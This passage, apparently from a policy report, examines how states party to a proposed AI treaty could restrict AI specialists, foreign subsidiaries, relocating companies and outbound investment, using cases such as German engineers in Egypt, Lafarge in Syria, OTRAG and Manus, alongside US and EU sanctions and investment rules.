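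The Chinese clause was in force for only about four weeks. Global Trade Alert's *China* entry gives 6 November 2025 as its end date, after Presidents Trump and Xi reached a trade truce. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that the suspension was due to expire in November 2026, but the ministry extended it to 10 January 2027 while trade talks continued. There is therefore almost no record of enforcement. The episode shows that a government can trade away a control on its own specialists, as it can a tariff. Members of an AI agreement would want a treaty duty that no member could suspend as part of a separate bargain.

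China has also begun to restrict foreign travel by its AI specialists. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (黃, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg report that by September the requirement had spread to some of their spouses and children, even for short trips. The requirement was not a general ban on leaving, and it was unclear whether it covered every restricted employee's family.

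State Council Order No. 841, a published regulation, took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4 allows the authorities to stop a citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken rules on exporting technology and may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, read this as requiring an actual violation, so a person's occupation or employer alone is not enough to justify a ban. Officials must also give written reasons, except in national security and criminal cases. The travel approvals that Bloomberg described seem to depend on a person's importance to the industry, which Song and Guan say is insufficient. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the order's terms are vague and easy to adjust.

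Exit approval is probably the most effective of these controls, but it is also the most intrusive. It treats people as suspects because they are skilled, and holding back a spouse or child comes close to taking a hostage. A liberal democracy could hardly copy it, even if its constitution allowed it. However, if China joined an AI agreement, it would already have a system for keeping its researchers from leaving for non-member states.

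Taiwan focuses on the recruiter. Its law bars Chinese companies from doing business on the island without permission, so an unapproved recruitment office is illegal regardless of what the engineers it hires later do. In March 2025 investigators announced that they had searched 34 places and interviewed 90 people in cases against eleven Chinese companies. They accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa to set up a Taiwanese subsidiary and hire engineers. Taiwan had investigated around a hundred such cases since late 2020.

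Evidence in these cases is available locally, because a recruitment office has a lease, a payroll and local managers. But this method does little to stop specialists who don't need a recruiter. Liang Mong-song, a senior research manager at the chipmaker TSMC, went to its South Korean rival Samsung. TSMC sued, and Taiwan's courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, where he led the work on more advanced chips.

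### German rocket engineers in Egypt

A West German case from the 1960s allows a rough comparison of threats, law and money as ways to control specialists. Egypt under President Nasser hired several hundred German and Austrian specialists to build jet aircraft and rockets. Some of the rocket engineers came from a research institute in Stuttgart under Eugen Sänger, who advised the Egyptians himself. In 1961 the West German government, which helped fund the institute, pressed him to stop, and he did. His colleague Wolfgang Pilz moved to Egypt and led the work there. Because Pilz no longer worked for the institute, the government could not put pressure on him through it.

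Egypt test-fired its first rockets in July 1962, and Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, began a campaign against the engineers. Heinz Krug, who ran a supply company for the project in Munich, disappeared that September. A letter bomb badly injured Pilz's secretary in November, and another parcel killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory. In March 1963 Swiss police arrested two men working for Israel who had threatened the daughter of another engineer. The scandal helped force out the head of Mossad. Most of the engineers stayed in Egypt throughout the campaign.

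Israel also asked West Germany for a law, and members of the Bundestag supported one in 1963. The proposals included requiring Germans to get permission before working on weapons abroad. Officials doubted that the constitution allowed such a law or that anyone could enforce it in Egypt, and the Bundestag never passed one. West Germany did not make it a crime for Germans to help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons abroad until 1990, after the discovery that a German company had helped build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya.

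From about 1964 the West German government and German companies offered the engineers well-paid jobs at home, and most of the rocket specialists had left by the end of 1965. The offers were a major reason, but the engineers had others. Egypt was short of money, the rockets still had no working guidance system, and relations between the two countries collapsed in 1965 over West Germany's ties with Israel. Specialists would find it harder to leave a well-funded AI laboratory that was making progress.

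### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

In late 1992 Russian officials stopped a group of missile specialists and their families at a Moscow airport, about to leave for North Korea. The Soviet Union had collapsed a year earlier, and many weapons institutes could barely pay their staff. In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which began work in Moscow in 1994. It paid weapons scientists directly, free of tax, to do civilian research at their own institutes.

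Over about two decades, the centre spent more than $800 million on some 2,700 projects involving over 70,000 scientists and team members. That is roughly $12,000 a person, including equipment and overheads. The whole programme was very cheap compared with defending against one new nuclear power.

The best evidence that the money helped comes from a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. But these were only stated intentions, and scientists who won grants may already have had better prospects and closer ties to the West. Very few former Soviet scientists are known to have joined such programmes, but nobody knows how many would have gone without the payments.

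American auditors were more critical. In 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out that most recipients worked on the projects part-time and could continue developing weapons for Russia. In 2007 it examined a related Energy Department programme and found that more than half of the paid participants in its sample had claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. Payment schemes tend to attract people who would have stayed anyway. The host country can also end such a scheme. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw, and the centre later moved to Kazakhstan.

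### Choosing between a licence, a ban and a salary

A licence suits jobs that are usually harmless, such as an engineer's move to a foreign company that builds translation software or medical tools. Officials can check the employer and attach conditions, and the applicant gets a clear answer. Licensing works only if officials can decide quickly and have some way to learn what happens afterwards, which they lacked in Abu Dhabi. Under an AI agreement, a foreign laboratory that let inspectors see its computing records could earn routine approval for its staff. This would give companies in non-member states a reason to cooperate even if their governments did not.

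If a project is openly meant to exceed the agreement's limits, a member should list it and ban its own nationals from working on it, rather than license their work. The chip rule suggests that such a ban will work best on specialists who have careers, employers and property in member states, and least well on founders like Yin whose lives are already elsewhere.

A salary helps specialists most when they are about to lose their work. An agreement that halted large training runs would put many of the world's most capable AI researchers in that position at once, and a non-member state might offer them the same work at higher pay. Paying 500 of them $2 million a year each to stay would cost $1 billion a year, more than the Moscow centre spent in two decades. Governments could still afford this if they believed the danger justified a treaty. They would have to choose recipients by ability and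 avoid paying everyone who threatens to leave.

Pay alone may not keep AI researchers from joining foreign projects. Soviet scientists needed an income, but a leading AI researcher may already be rich and mainly want to continue the research. The offer would have to include interesting problems and plenty of computing power for permitted work, perhaps on medicine or AI safety. Part of the salary could go into an account that pays out only after the researcher has done no prohibited work for several years. A researcher who left for a foreign project before the payout would lose this money, even if no court could bring her back.

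## Reaching foreign subsidiaries and companies that move abroad

Even if a member state kept all its researchers at home, a laboratory's foreign subsidiary could still hire local engineers and rent processors, and the subsidiary is legally a company of the host state. Governments have several ways to reach such a company, most of them developed in sanctions law. They have had more trouble with companies that move abroad entirely.

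### Whose company is it?

Barcelona Traction was a Canadian holding company that supplied electricity in Spain through its subsidiaries. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium later sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders. The International Court of Justice (1970) rejected the claim, holding that any right to complain belonged to Canada, where the company was incorporated and had its registered office. The judgment treats a company and its shareholders as separate persons, so shareholders own their shares but have no right to the company's assets while it exists.

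Because of this separation, even a wholly owned foreign subsidiary does not automatically share its parent's nationality. But the judgment concerned which state may bring a claim for a company, not which state may regulate it. The International Court of Justice noted that some governments protect a company only if it also has its seat, management or centre of control in their territory, or if their nationals own a large part of it. It added that no single test of a "genuine connection" had won general acceptance. It also accepted that courts may "lift the corporate veil", meaning look past a company to the people behind it, for example to stop them evading a legal duty. Members of an AI agreement could therefore agree among themselves to treat a foreign company as theirs if their nationals own or control it, but the host state would not have to accept this.

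A member can bind a foreign subsidiary's parent, the subsidiary itself because of who owns it, or the member's own citizens among the subsidiary's directors and staff. For years, American sanctions on Iran relied on binding parents and individuals. US persons could not approve, finance or guarantee a foreign subsidiary's Iranian deals, or change company procedures so that a deal no longer needed their approval. But a subsidiary that foreigners ran independently could trade with Iran. Halliburton, a Texas oil services company, worked in Iran until 2007 through a subsidiary registered in the Cayman Islands and run from Dubai.

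Binding only the parent would work better against an AI laboratory at first, because a new subsidiary needs the parent's code, money and trained models. Once the subsidiary has its own investors and copies of the code and models, it needs the parent much less.

### Sixty per cent of sixty per cent

A rule that binds subsidiaries through ownership has to specify how to count indirect ownership. Suppose laboratory A, in a member state, owns 60% of holding company B, in a third country, and B owns 60% of C, which trains models in a non-member state. A's proportional share of C is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, but A still controls C because A can outvote B's other shareholders and B can outvote C's other shareholders.

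Suppose A owns 60% of B, B owns 60% of C, and the rule covers any company that A owns "50% or more". Under proportional counting, A owns 36% of C, so the rule does not cover C. Under the chain method, the rule covers B, so B's whole 60% stake in C counts as A's and the rule covers C too. If C needs $10 billion in capital, B puts in $6 billion, of which A supplies only $3.6 billion. Proportional counting would therefore exempt a laboratory that A controls because other investors supplied most of its capital.

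The chain method also has a weakness. Suppose A sells 11% of B to a friendly fund and keeps 49%. B and C are then no longer covered, although A's proportional share of C has fallen only from 36% to 29.4%. If the other owners of B are scattered funds that rarely vote, A still controls both companies.

A parent company could avoid an ownership test by cutting its stake in a subsidiary to just below 50%. A control test can prevent this because it depends on who appoints the subsidiary's board or directs its work. Control is harder to prove than a shareholding, because it may depend on a private contract or on one supplier's goodwill. An AI agreement could use both tests and presume that a parent still has control if it sold down to just below 50% after negotiations began. The parent would then have to prove otherwise.

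### Fining the parent for what the subsidiary does

In 2012 Congress closed the gap that Halliburton had used. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, implemented the statute through its *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012). Section 560.215, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibitions on foreign entities*, covers companies outside the United States that a US person owns or controls. They may not knowingly do business with Iran's government, or anyone under its jurisdiction, if a US person could not do the same business.

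A company is covered if a US person holds at least half of it by vote or value, holds a majority of its board seats, or otherwise controls its actions, policies or personnel decisions. It therefore remains covered if its US parent reduces its stake to 49% but still chooses the managers. The prohibition applies to the foreign company, but the US parent is liable for the civil penalty, so OFAC does not have to collect money abroad.

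Kollmorgen, a Virginia company that makes electric motors, bought the Turkish firm Elsim in 2013 and told it to stop its Iranian business. Elsim's management kept sending engineers to Iran and had them record the trips as holidays, until an employee reported it on Kollmorgen's ethics hotline. In 2019 Kollmorgen settled with the US Treasury for just $13,381, partly because it had tried hard to prevent the trade and had reported it. The Treasury also put the Turkish manager responsible on a sanctions list. An AI regulator could similarly treat a careful parent company leniently and penalise the foreign manager who deceived it.

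The United States has rarely used this design. According to the *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556*, the Iran sanctions programme is the only one under the emergency powers statute that extends most of its prohibitions to foreign companies in this way. The embargo on Cuba, which rests on an older statute, has a similar rule. The Treasury relaxed the Iran rule in 2016 as part of the nuclear deal, letting foreign subsidiaries trade with Iran while most restrictions on American companies remained. It withdrew that permission in 2018.

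### The European duty to try

The European Union reaches foreign subsidiaries through their European parents, because it does not apply its sanctions directly to companies incorporated elsewhere. Since June 2024, Article 8a of its regulation on Russia has required European companies to "undertake their best efforts" to ensure that the foreign companies they own or control do not undermine the sanctions, according to K&L Gates' *Article 8a Best Efforts Explained* (2025). A similar clause covers the sanctions on Belarus.

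A foreign subsidiary of an EU company does not break EU law by selling banned machines to Russia, but its parent does if it could have prevented the sale and did not try. What the parent must do depends largely on its "degree of effective control" over the subsidiary, according to Mondaq's *Extraterritorial Application of EU Sanctions Targeting Russia*. A parent may also be in breach if it lets the subsidiary use its intellectual property to supply banned goods. An AI laboratory under an equivalent duty would have to revoke the subsidiary's licence to its code, stop sending updates and cut off the subsidiary's access to the company's servers.

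Hughes Hubbard's *European Commission Releases FAQs on the “Best Effort” Obligation under EU Sanctions* explains that a parent company is liable under this duty if it knows what a subsidiary is doing and lets it continue, and that a parent that pleads ignorance must show that it made proper checks.

The duty is weaker where the host state objects. Oppenhoff's *New EU Commission FAQs on the "Best Efforts" Obligation in Art. 8a* reports that companies were unsure what to do when they had little control over a subsidiary or when local law restricted compliance. The 2024 amendment requires only what is feasible, and it allows for cases where foreign legislation deprives a parent of control through no fault of its own. A non-member state could exploit this by forbidding local AI companies to follow foreign owners' instructions about training runs. The parent could then do nothing and still comply.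 An AI agreement should at least require a parent in that position to stop supplying the subsidiary with money, code and staff.

### The suspended affiliates rule

American export controls restrict sales to particular foreign companies, but those companies can buy through affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of companies that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones.

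The rule combined the stakes of several listed owners. It also used the chain method, counting stakes held by companies that were restricted only because of who owned them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If A were on the list, C would be restricted even though A's proportional share was only 36%. But the rule had no separate control test, so A could end the restrictions on both companies by reducing its stake in B to 49%.

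Exporters also needed a licence if they knew that a listed company owned part of a customer but could not find out how much, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. A rule like this gives customers a reason to disclose their owners when doing so would show that no licence is needed.

The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. The United States suspended it from 10 November 2025 in exchange for China's suspension of its rare-earth controls, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and China has extended its own suspension to the same date. Until then, the restrictions cover a listed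 company's branches but not its legally separate affiliates, unless BIS lists those too, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

Since 19 November 2026, a newer BIS rule has required exporters to get a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS identifies these companies by where they, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters. This test, which the rule on American chip engineers also uses, avoids counting shares. It covers a Chinese laboratory's subsidiary in Malaysia wherever the subsidiary is incorporated. An AI agreement could use the same test to stop members' cloud companies from renting processors to an outside project's subsidiaries.

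| Design | Who has the duty | Which companies it covers | Easiest way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Iran rule | The foreign subsidiary, with civil penalties for its American parent | Those that a US person half owns or otherwise controls | Selling the subsidiary and giving up control |
| EU "best efforts" | The European parent | Non-EU companies that it owns or controls | A host-state law that removes the parent's control |
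| US affiliates rule (suspended) | Exporters and others who supply controlled goods | Those at least half owned by listed companies, through any number of links | A sale down to 49% |

The Iran rule is the best model for the laboratory's subsidiary because it covers the forbidden work itself and penalizes a company that the government can punish. The affiliates rule would be more useful against an outside project that sets up new companies to buy chips.

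### Lafarge in Syria

The French cement company Lafarge kept a plant running in northern Syria after the civil war had driven out other multinationals. To do so, it paid armed groups, including Islamic State, through its subsidiary Lafarge Cement Syria. American and French prosecutors both held the parent company responsible.

In October 2022 Lafarge and the subsidiary pleaded guilty in a federal court in Brooklyn to conspiring to support terrorist organisations, and agreed to pay about $778 million in fines and forfeiture. Neither company was American, but some of the payments had gone through New York banks in dollars. American prosecutors might have similar grounds to charge an outside AI project that pays for processors in dollars.

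In the French case, a Paris court convicted Lafarge and eight individuals, four of them former top executives, of financing terrorism and violating international sanctions on 13 April 2026 (Kiefer and Lavite, *An unprecedented verdict*, 2026). The payments came to nearly €5.6 million in 2013 and 2014, according to ICTJ's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Jihadists in Syria* (2026). Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, received six years in prison and had to start serving them immediately. His former deputy, Christian Herrault, received five years.

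The court could convict Lafarge without treating its Syrian subsidiary as French, because it found that Lafont, who headed the parent company, had "approved the principle of doing business with terrorist entities", according to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026). In January 2024, however, France's highest court held that French employment law did not apply to the plant's Syrian workers, as Global Cement's *Lafarge found guilty* notes. Prosecutors can thus prosecute a parent company whose head office makes the decisions, but an AI laboratory that expected a prosecution could leave those decisions to foreign managers.

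Lafarge's French fine was only €1.125 million (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Le cimentier Lafarge reconnu coupable de financement du terrorisme en Syrie*, 2026), about a fifth of what the company had paid the armed groups. This was the maximum French law allows for a company convicted of this offence, five times the €225,000 maximum for an individual. Such a fine would be negligible to a laboratory with billions to spend on a training run, so an AI statute would need penalties tied to revenue or to the cost of the run.

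The case was also slow. Former employees and campaigners filed a complaint in 2016, two years after the payments ended, and the verdict came ten years later. Lafont's lawyer has said his client will appeal. Such a prosecution may deter other executives, but it is too slow to stop a training run that takes a few months.

### OTRAG's rockets leave Germany

Rules for parent companies are of little use if the parent itself moves abroad. The West German company OTRAG, which Lutz Kayser founded in the 1970s, wanted to launch satellites cheaply on rockets assembled from many identical tubes. It had about 600 private investors and needed a large, empty test range, which it leased from Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Reason's *African Deception* (1978) described a 24-year lease that let OTRAG discipline its own staff, exempted them from Zairian law and closed the area's airspace to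 other aircraft. Zaire was to receive annual payments, the free launch of a reconnaissance satellite and a discount on later launches.

The United States, the Soviet Union and West Germany all worried that the technology could be used in missiles, according to *Geopolitics and Technological Containment of Private Spaceflight*. Zaire ended the lease in 1979 under foreign pressure, reportedly after West Germany promised it more development aid.

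OTRAG moved to Libya, where it launched a rocket from an oasis in the Sahara in March 1981. A West German government spokesman expressed "particularly deep concern", according to a press report translated in JPRS's *Near East/North Africa Report*. According to Western intelligence reports, Libyan military officials were running much of the operation. The company denied any military purpose but halted its work there later that year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *German rocketmaker halts operations in Libya*. The Libyan military reportedly seized its equipment in 1982.

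Even then, some of OTRAG's people may have stayed in Libya. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cites reports that Kayser remained there until the mid-1980s and that about 100 German engineers were working on a missile near the old OTRAG site in 1989.

West Germany had some influence over Zaire because it could offer aid, but it had much less over Libya. Pressure on Zaire thus drove the company to Libya, a more dangerous host. Members of an AI agreement would run the same risk if they pushed a project out of a country that allowed some inspections and into one that allowed none.

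In 1990 West Germany began requiring permission to provide services for foreign rocket projects. The rule, set out in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Aufhebbare Achte Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (1990), applied to residents and to most German citizens living abroad. It exempted European Space Agency projects and work in a list of friendly countries. The government cited German engineers' work in Egypt, Argentina and Iraq, not OTRAG. Because the rule covered any guided missile capable of carrying weapons, a company could no longer avoid it by having a peaceful purpose.

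### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that does tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched the product in March 2025, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Two months later, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore, where its parent company reincorporated, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

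According to the news site Semafor, the US Treasury asked in May 2025 about Benchmark's investment in Manus, because American rules restrict investment in Chinese AI. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly approved the deal because Manus built on other companies' models and its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands. No penalty has become public. China Money Network describes Manus's reincorporation in Singapore as a way around the American restrictions. That move alone may not have been enough, because the rules also cover companies that are at least half owned by Chinese citizens.

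Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the deal unwound in the spring of 2026 on national security grounds. Manus was by then a Singaporean company with an American owner, but Meta had reasons to comply, including its Chinese advertisers, who provided about a tenth of its revenue in 2024.

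Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to stop using the product, while Manus's founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since the acquisition. By September, it was operating independently again under its founders (TechNode, 2026, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*).

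China reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, but there is no sign that the company moved back to China. The order also could not remove what Meta's engineers had learned in months of working with Manus. The case suggests that a large state can undo such a sale if the buyer needs its market, but Meta might ignore the same order from a small member of an AI agreement.

### What an exit rule would need

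China intervened after the move and the sale were complete. An exit rule would require a frontier AI developer to get permission before it moved its headquarters, reincorporated abroad or transferred important assets to a foreign company. Regulators could allow moves to other member states fairly easily and refuse moves to states outside the agreement.

Physical assets are the easiest to keep from moving abroad, because processors are bulky and expensive and members would already control their export. But a company that rents its processors has none to ship, so the regulator would also need to tell members' cloud providers to close the company's accounts.

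Code is much harder to keep in a country. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each. A ten-gigabit connection can copy that in under half an hour. Once a copy is abroad, deleting the original doesn't remove it. The rule would have to apply before anyone plans to leave, by limiting who can copy a model, logging every large transfer and barring foreign subsidiaries from holding full copies. It would still not stop an employee from leaving with the knowledge of how the training worked.

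The rule could regulate what a company does with its staff without forbidding individuals to leave. A member could require a laboratory to get permission before it organises a transfer, for example by offering sixty researchers jobs at its foreign subsidiary. The member could also require notice before a laboratory closes a research team, which would give the government time to offer those researchers other work.

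Some companies would leave without permission, and American tax law offers a model for dealing with them. Since 2004, if a foreign company takes over an American one and the old shareholders own at least 80% of the new parent, the United States generally taxes the parent as an American company. Members could similarly treat a relocated laboratory as their own for several years if it kept most of its owners or senior researchers. The host state would not have to recognise this status, but members could still reach the laboratory's investors, suppliers and bank accounts in member states.

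The rule would also have to apply from the day negotiations became public, or companies would leave before it took effect. It would still not cover founders who set up abroad from the start, because their companies would never have moved. To reach those companies, members would have to rely on their authority over the founders and investors.

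## Bans on direct investment in foreign AI developers

Founders who set up a laboratory in a country outside an AI agreement still need money for processors and salaries, and member countries can forbid their own investors to supply it. The United States has the most developed rules of this kind, known as outbound investment screening. Since 2 January 2025, it has banned some American investments in Chinese companies that work on AI, chips or quantum computers, and required investors to report others. The programme aims to slow China's military development, not to limit AI everywhere, but an AI agreement could reuse many of its definitions.

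### Which investors, deals and companies the rules cover

The regulation now in force, the U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), applies to US persons. The term covers an American investing from Shanghai and a Chinese citizen signing a deal while visiting San Francisco. Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound* notes that it also covers American companies' foreign branches.

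The US outbound investment rule mainly covers deals that would make the investor a part-owner, such as buying shares, buying or converting an instrument that can turn into shares, and lending on terms that give the lender some of an owner's rights. It also covers building a new business in China, joint ventures and certain stakes in foreign funds. Most purchases of listed shares are exempt. The rule does not cover ordinary bank loans or renting out processors for cash, so an American lender could finance a Chinese laboratory's data centre if it took no shares and had no say in the business. Frontier developers need so much equipment that an AI agreement would have to cover large loans and computing contracts too.

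The investor then has to find out whether the regulation covers the foreign company. It covers any Chinese company that does a listed kind of work. "Chinese" includes companies organised, headquartered or mainly doing business in China, and companies elsewhere if Chinese citizens, companies or government bodies own at least half of them. The regulation also covers a foreign company that holds a stake in a Chinese developer, or controls one by contract, if that developer accounts for more than half of the foreign company's revenue, profit, capital spending or operating costs.

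Suppose a Singapore holding company has yearly operating costs of $100 million and spends $60 million of that through a laboratory it owns in Beijing. Americans may not invest freely in the company, even if Singaporeans own every share. If the company moves enough researchers to Singapore to cut the laboratory's share of costs to $40 million, and the laboratory's share of the company's other figures also falls below half, Americans may invest freely.

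If an AI agreement banned investment only in developers in one country, the ban would not cover a laboratory that moved from there to another non-member state. Members could instead ban investment in any company that trains large models outside the agreement's inspections, wherever it is.

### What an investor must find out

The prohibition applies only if the investor knows the relevant facts, but the regulation defines knowledge broadly. Like the chip rule, it includes awareness that a fact is highly probable. It also includes anything that "a reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed. In judging an inquiry, the Treasury considers what the investor asked the company, what written assurances the investor sought, and whether the investor checked public records and commercial databases. It treats evasive answers as a warning sign. An investor who learns only after closing that the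 regulation covered the deal has 30 days to report it.

Members of an AI agreement could reasonably hold investors to a stricter standard of knowledge than a laboratory's employees. Employees may be unable to learn how large a training run will be, but an investor can ask for the computing budget before committing money and decline to invest if the laboratory refuses to show it.

### Foreign subsidiaries and American partners in foreign funds

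The regulation covers investments that an American firm makes through a subsidiary abroad. It calls the subsidiary a controlled foreign entity if the firm holds more than half of its votes or more than half of the voting power on its board. The firm must report any of the subsidiary's deals that the firm would have had to report as its own, and must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent any that the firm could not lawfully have made itself. Like the EU's best-efforts duty, these duties bind the parent and not the foreign company.

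WilmerHale's (2024) comparison of the draft and final texts explains how the regulation counts indirect holdings. If an American investor owns more than half of a company, all of that company's votes in a laboratory count as the investor's. If it owns half or less, only a proportional share counts. Any votes the investor holds directly are then added. For example, suppose an American investor owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a laboratory. If the investor cuts its stake in the holding company to 49%, its indirect share of the laboratory falls from 60% to 29.4%, which is too little for control. But if it also owns 25% of the laboratory directly, its total is 54.4%, and the laboratory is still a controlled foreign entity.

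The Treasury considers measures such as compliance agreements, staff training and audits when it judges whether a parent did enough. The measures do not have to succeed, so if a subsidiary's managers hid a deal, as Kollmorgen's Turkish managers hid their work in Iran, the parent could still show that it had acted properly.

The regulation also covers Americans who work for investors it cannot bind. CustomsMobile's *Knowingly directing an otherwise prohibited transaction* reproduces a section that bars a US person from using authority at a foreign firm to approve a deal that would be illegal for an American. For example, a US citizen who is a partner in a London fund may not vote for an investment in a barred Chinese laboratory. She can comply by staying out of the decision, and her colleagues can then invest the fund's money.

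The rule on directing deals therefore denies the laboratory an American's judgement, but the London fund can still invest in it. If Britain belonged to the same AI agreement, its own ban would stop the fund. Otherwise, members could at least forbid their nationals to remain partners after such a deal, though that would be harsh on a partner who had opposed the deal.

### From computing thresholds to a ban on all AI

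The current regulation classifies AI developers by what their systems are for and the amount of computation used to train them. The higher threshold for general-purpose systems is 10²⁵ operations. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Final China Outbound Investment Rule* gives the lower threshold and a separate one for models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences.

| | Investment banned | Investment must be reported |
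|---|---|---|
| Use | Systems exclusively or intentionally for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes | Systems designed for those purposes among others, or intended for uses such as hacking tests and robot control |
| Training, any data | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²³ operations |
| Training, mainly biological data | More than 10²⁴ operations | More than 10²³ operations |
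| Treasury's proposal of October 2026 | Any AI system | None; the ban replaces reporting |

These thresholds are looser than those in MIRI's draft treaty. An American may fund a Chinese developer planning a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the size at which the treaty would ban the run itself. Members of an AI agreement would want notice before such a deal closes, but the investor need only report it within 30 days after closing, so the Treasury may not learn of it until the developer has the money.

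The programme was originally based on a presidential emergency order. On 18 December 2025 Congress gave it its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). The Act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries covered. It also lets the Treasury decide which technologies in each sector are subject to an investment ban and which to a reporting requirement, and add further technologies after consulting Congress and the public.

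On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed new regulations under the act. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that they would ban investment in covered companies that develop any AI system. The proposal calls AI systems "super intelligence systems", which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general and does not refer to the superintelligence that MIRI wants to prevent. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the definition covers anything that runs on a model, including industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones.

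Rhodium Group attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which had made it impossible to identify advanced models by a single number. If developers learn to get the same ability from a tenth of the computation, a fixed threshold lets through models ten times as advanced as intended. MIRI's draft responds to the same problem by restricting research into efficient training, but one country's investment rule cannot restrict that research abroad.

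In 2024 the Treasury considered a ban on the whole AI sector and rejected it, because the economic impact would be "significantly greater" and many commercial systems posed no danger to national security. A flat ban is easy to apply, since an investor needs to know only that the company develops AI, but it treats a maker of warehouse robots like a frontier laboratory. If an AI agreement banned investment in every AI company in a non-member state, that state's government would have another reason not to join. A better compromise would be to ban investment in all large developers by default and lift the ban for any that let inspectors check their computing records.

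The proposal would also cover any company that Chinese persons can direct, by contract or otherwise, even if they own less than half of it. Coverage would depend on where a company mainly does business as well as where it has its formal headquarters. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury wants to avoid another case like Manus, which moved to Singapore. Americans who run foreign firms would have to report any notifiable deals they direct there, as well as stay out of banned ones.

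The public can comment on the proposal until 7 December 2026. *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) notes that the act requires final regulations by 13 March 2027, that they will not apply to earlier deals, and that the thresholds in the table stay in force until then.

A ban set by statute is harder to bargain away than the export controls that the United States and China suspended in their trade truce, because only Congress can repeal a statute. But the Treasury would write the details and could exempt particular deals in the national interest, so a president who wanted a trade agreement could weaken the ban considerably.

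### About a hundred notifications and one fine

Investors sent the Treasury about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That is about 57 a year. In 2024 the Treasury had based its cost estimates on 318 notifications a year, a figure it called a theoretical maximum. The shortfall could mean that investors avoided Chinese technology altogether, chose deals outside the rules, or failed to report. The count alone cannot show which, and it does not measure how many deals investors dropped because of the ban.

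The Treasury has announced only one penalty under its Outbound Investment Security Program. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi did not report the deal, and the Treasury fined it $200,000, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). The investment itself was legal, and the fine for not reporting it was more than twice its value. ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reported that the Treasury imposed the fine in July 2026 but did not announce it until October.

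The case shows that the Treasury can find a very small deal by a foreign subsidiary through its own market monitoring. It is weaker evidence that the Treasury would find large, deliberate violations, which investors would try harder to hide. Nobody has yet paid a penalty for making a banned investment.

The possible penalties are large enough to matter to a big investor. The maximum civil fine in 2025 was $377,700 per violation (PolicyRisk, *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations*, 2025) or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater. An investor that secretly put $2 billion into a barred laboratory could owe $4 billion, whereas the French court could fine Lafarge only €1.125 million. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

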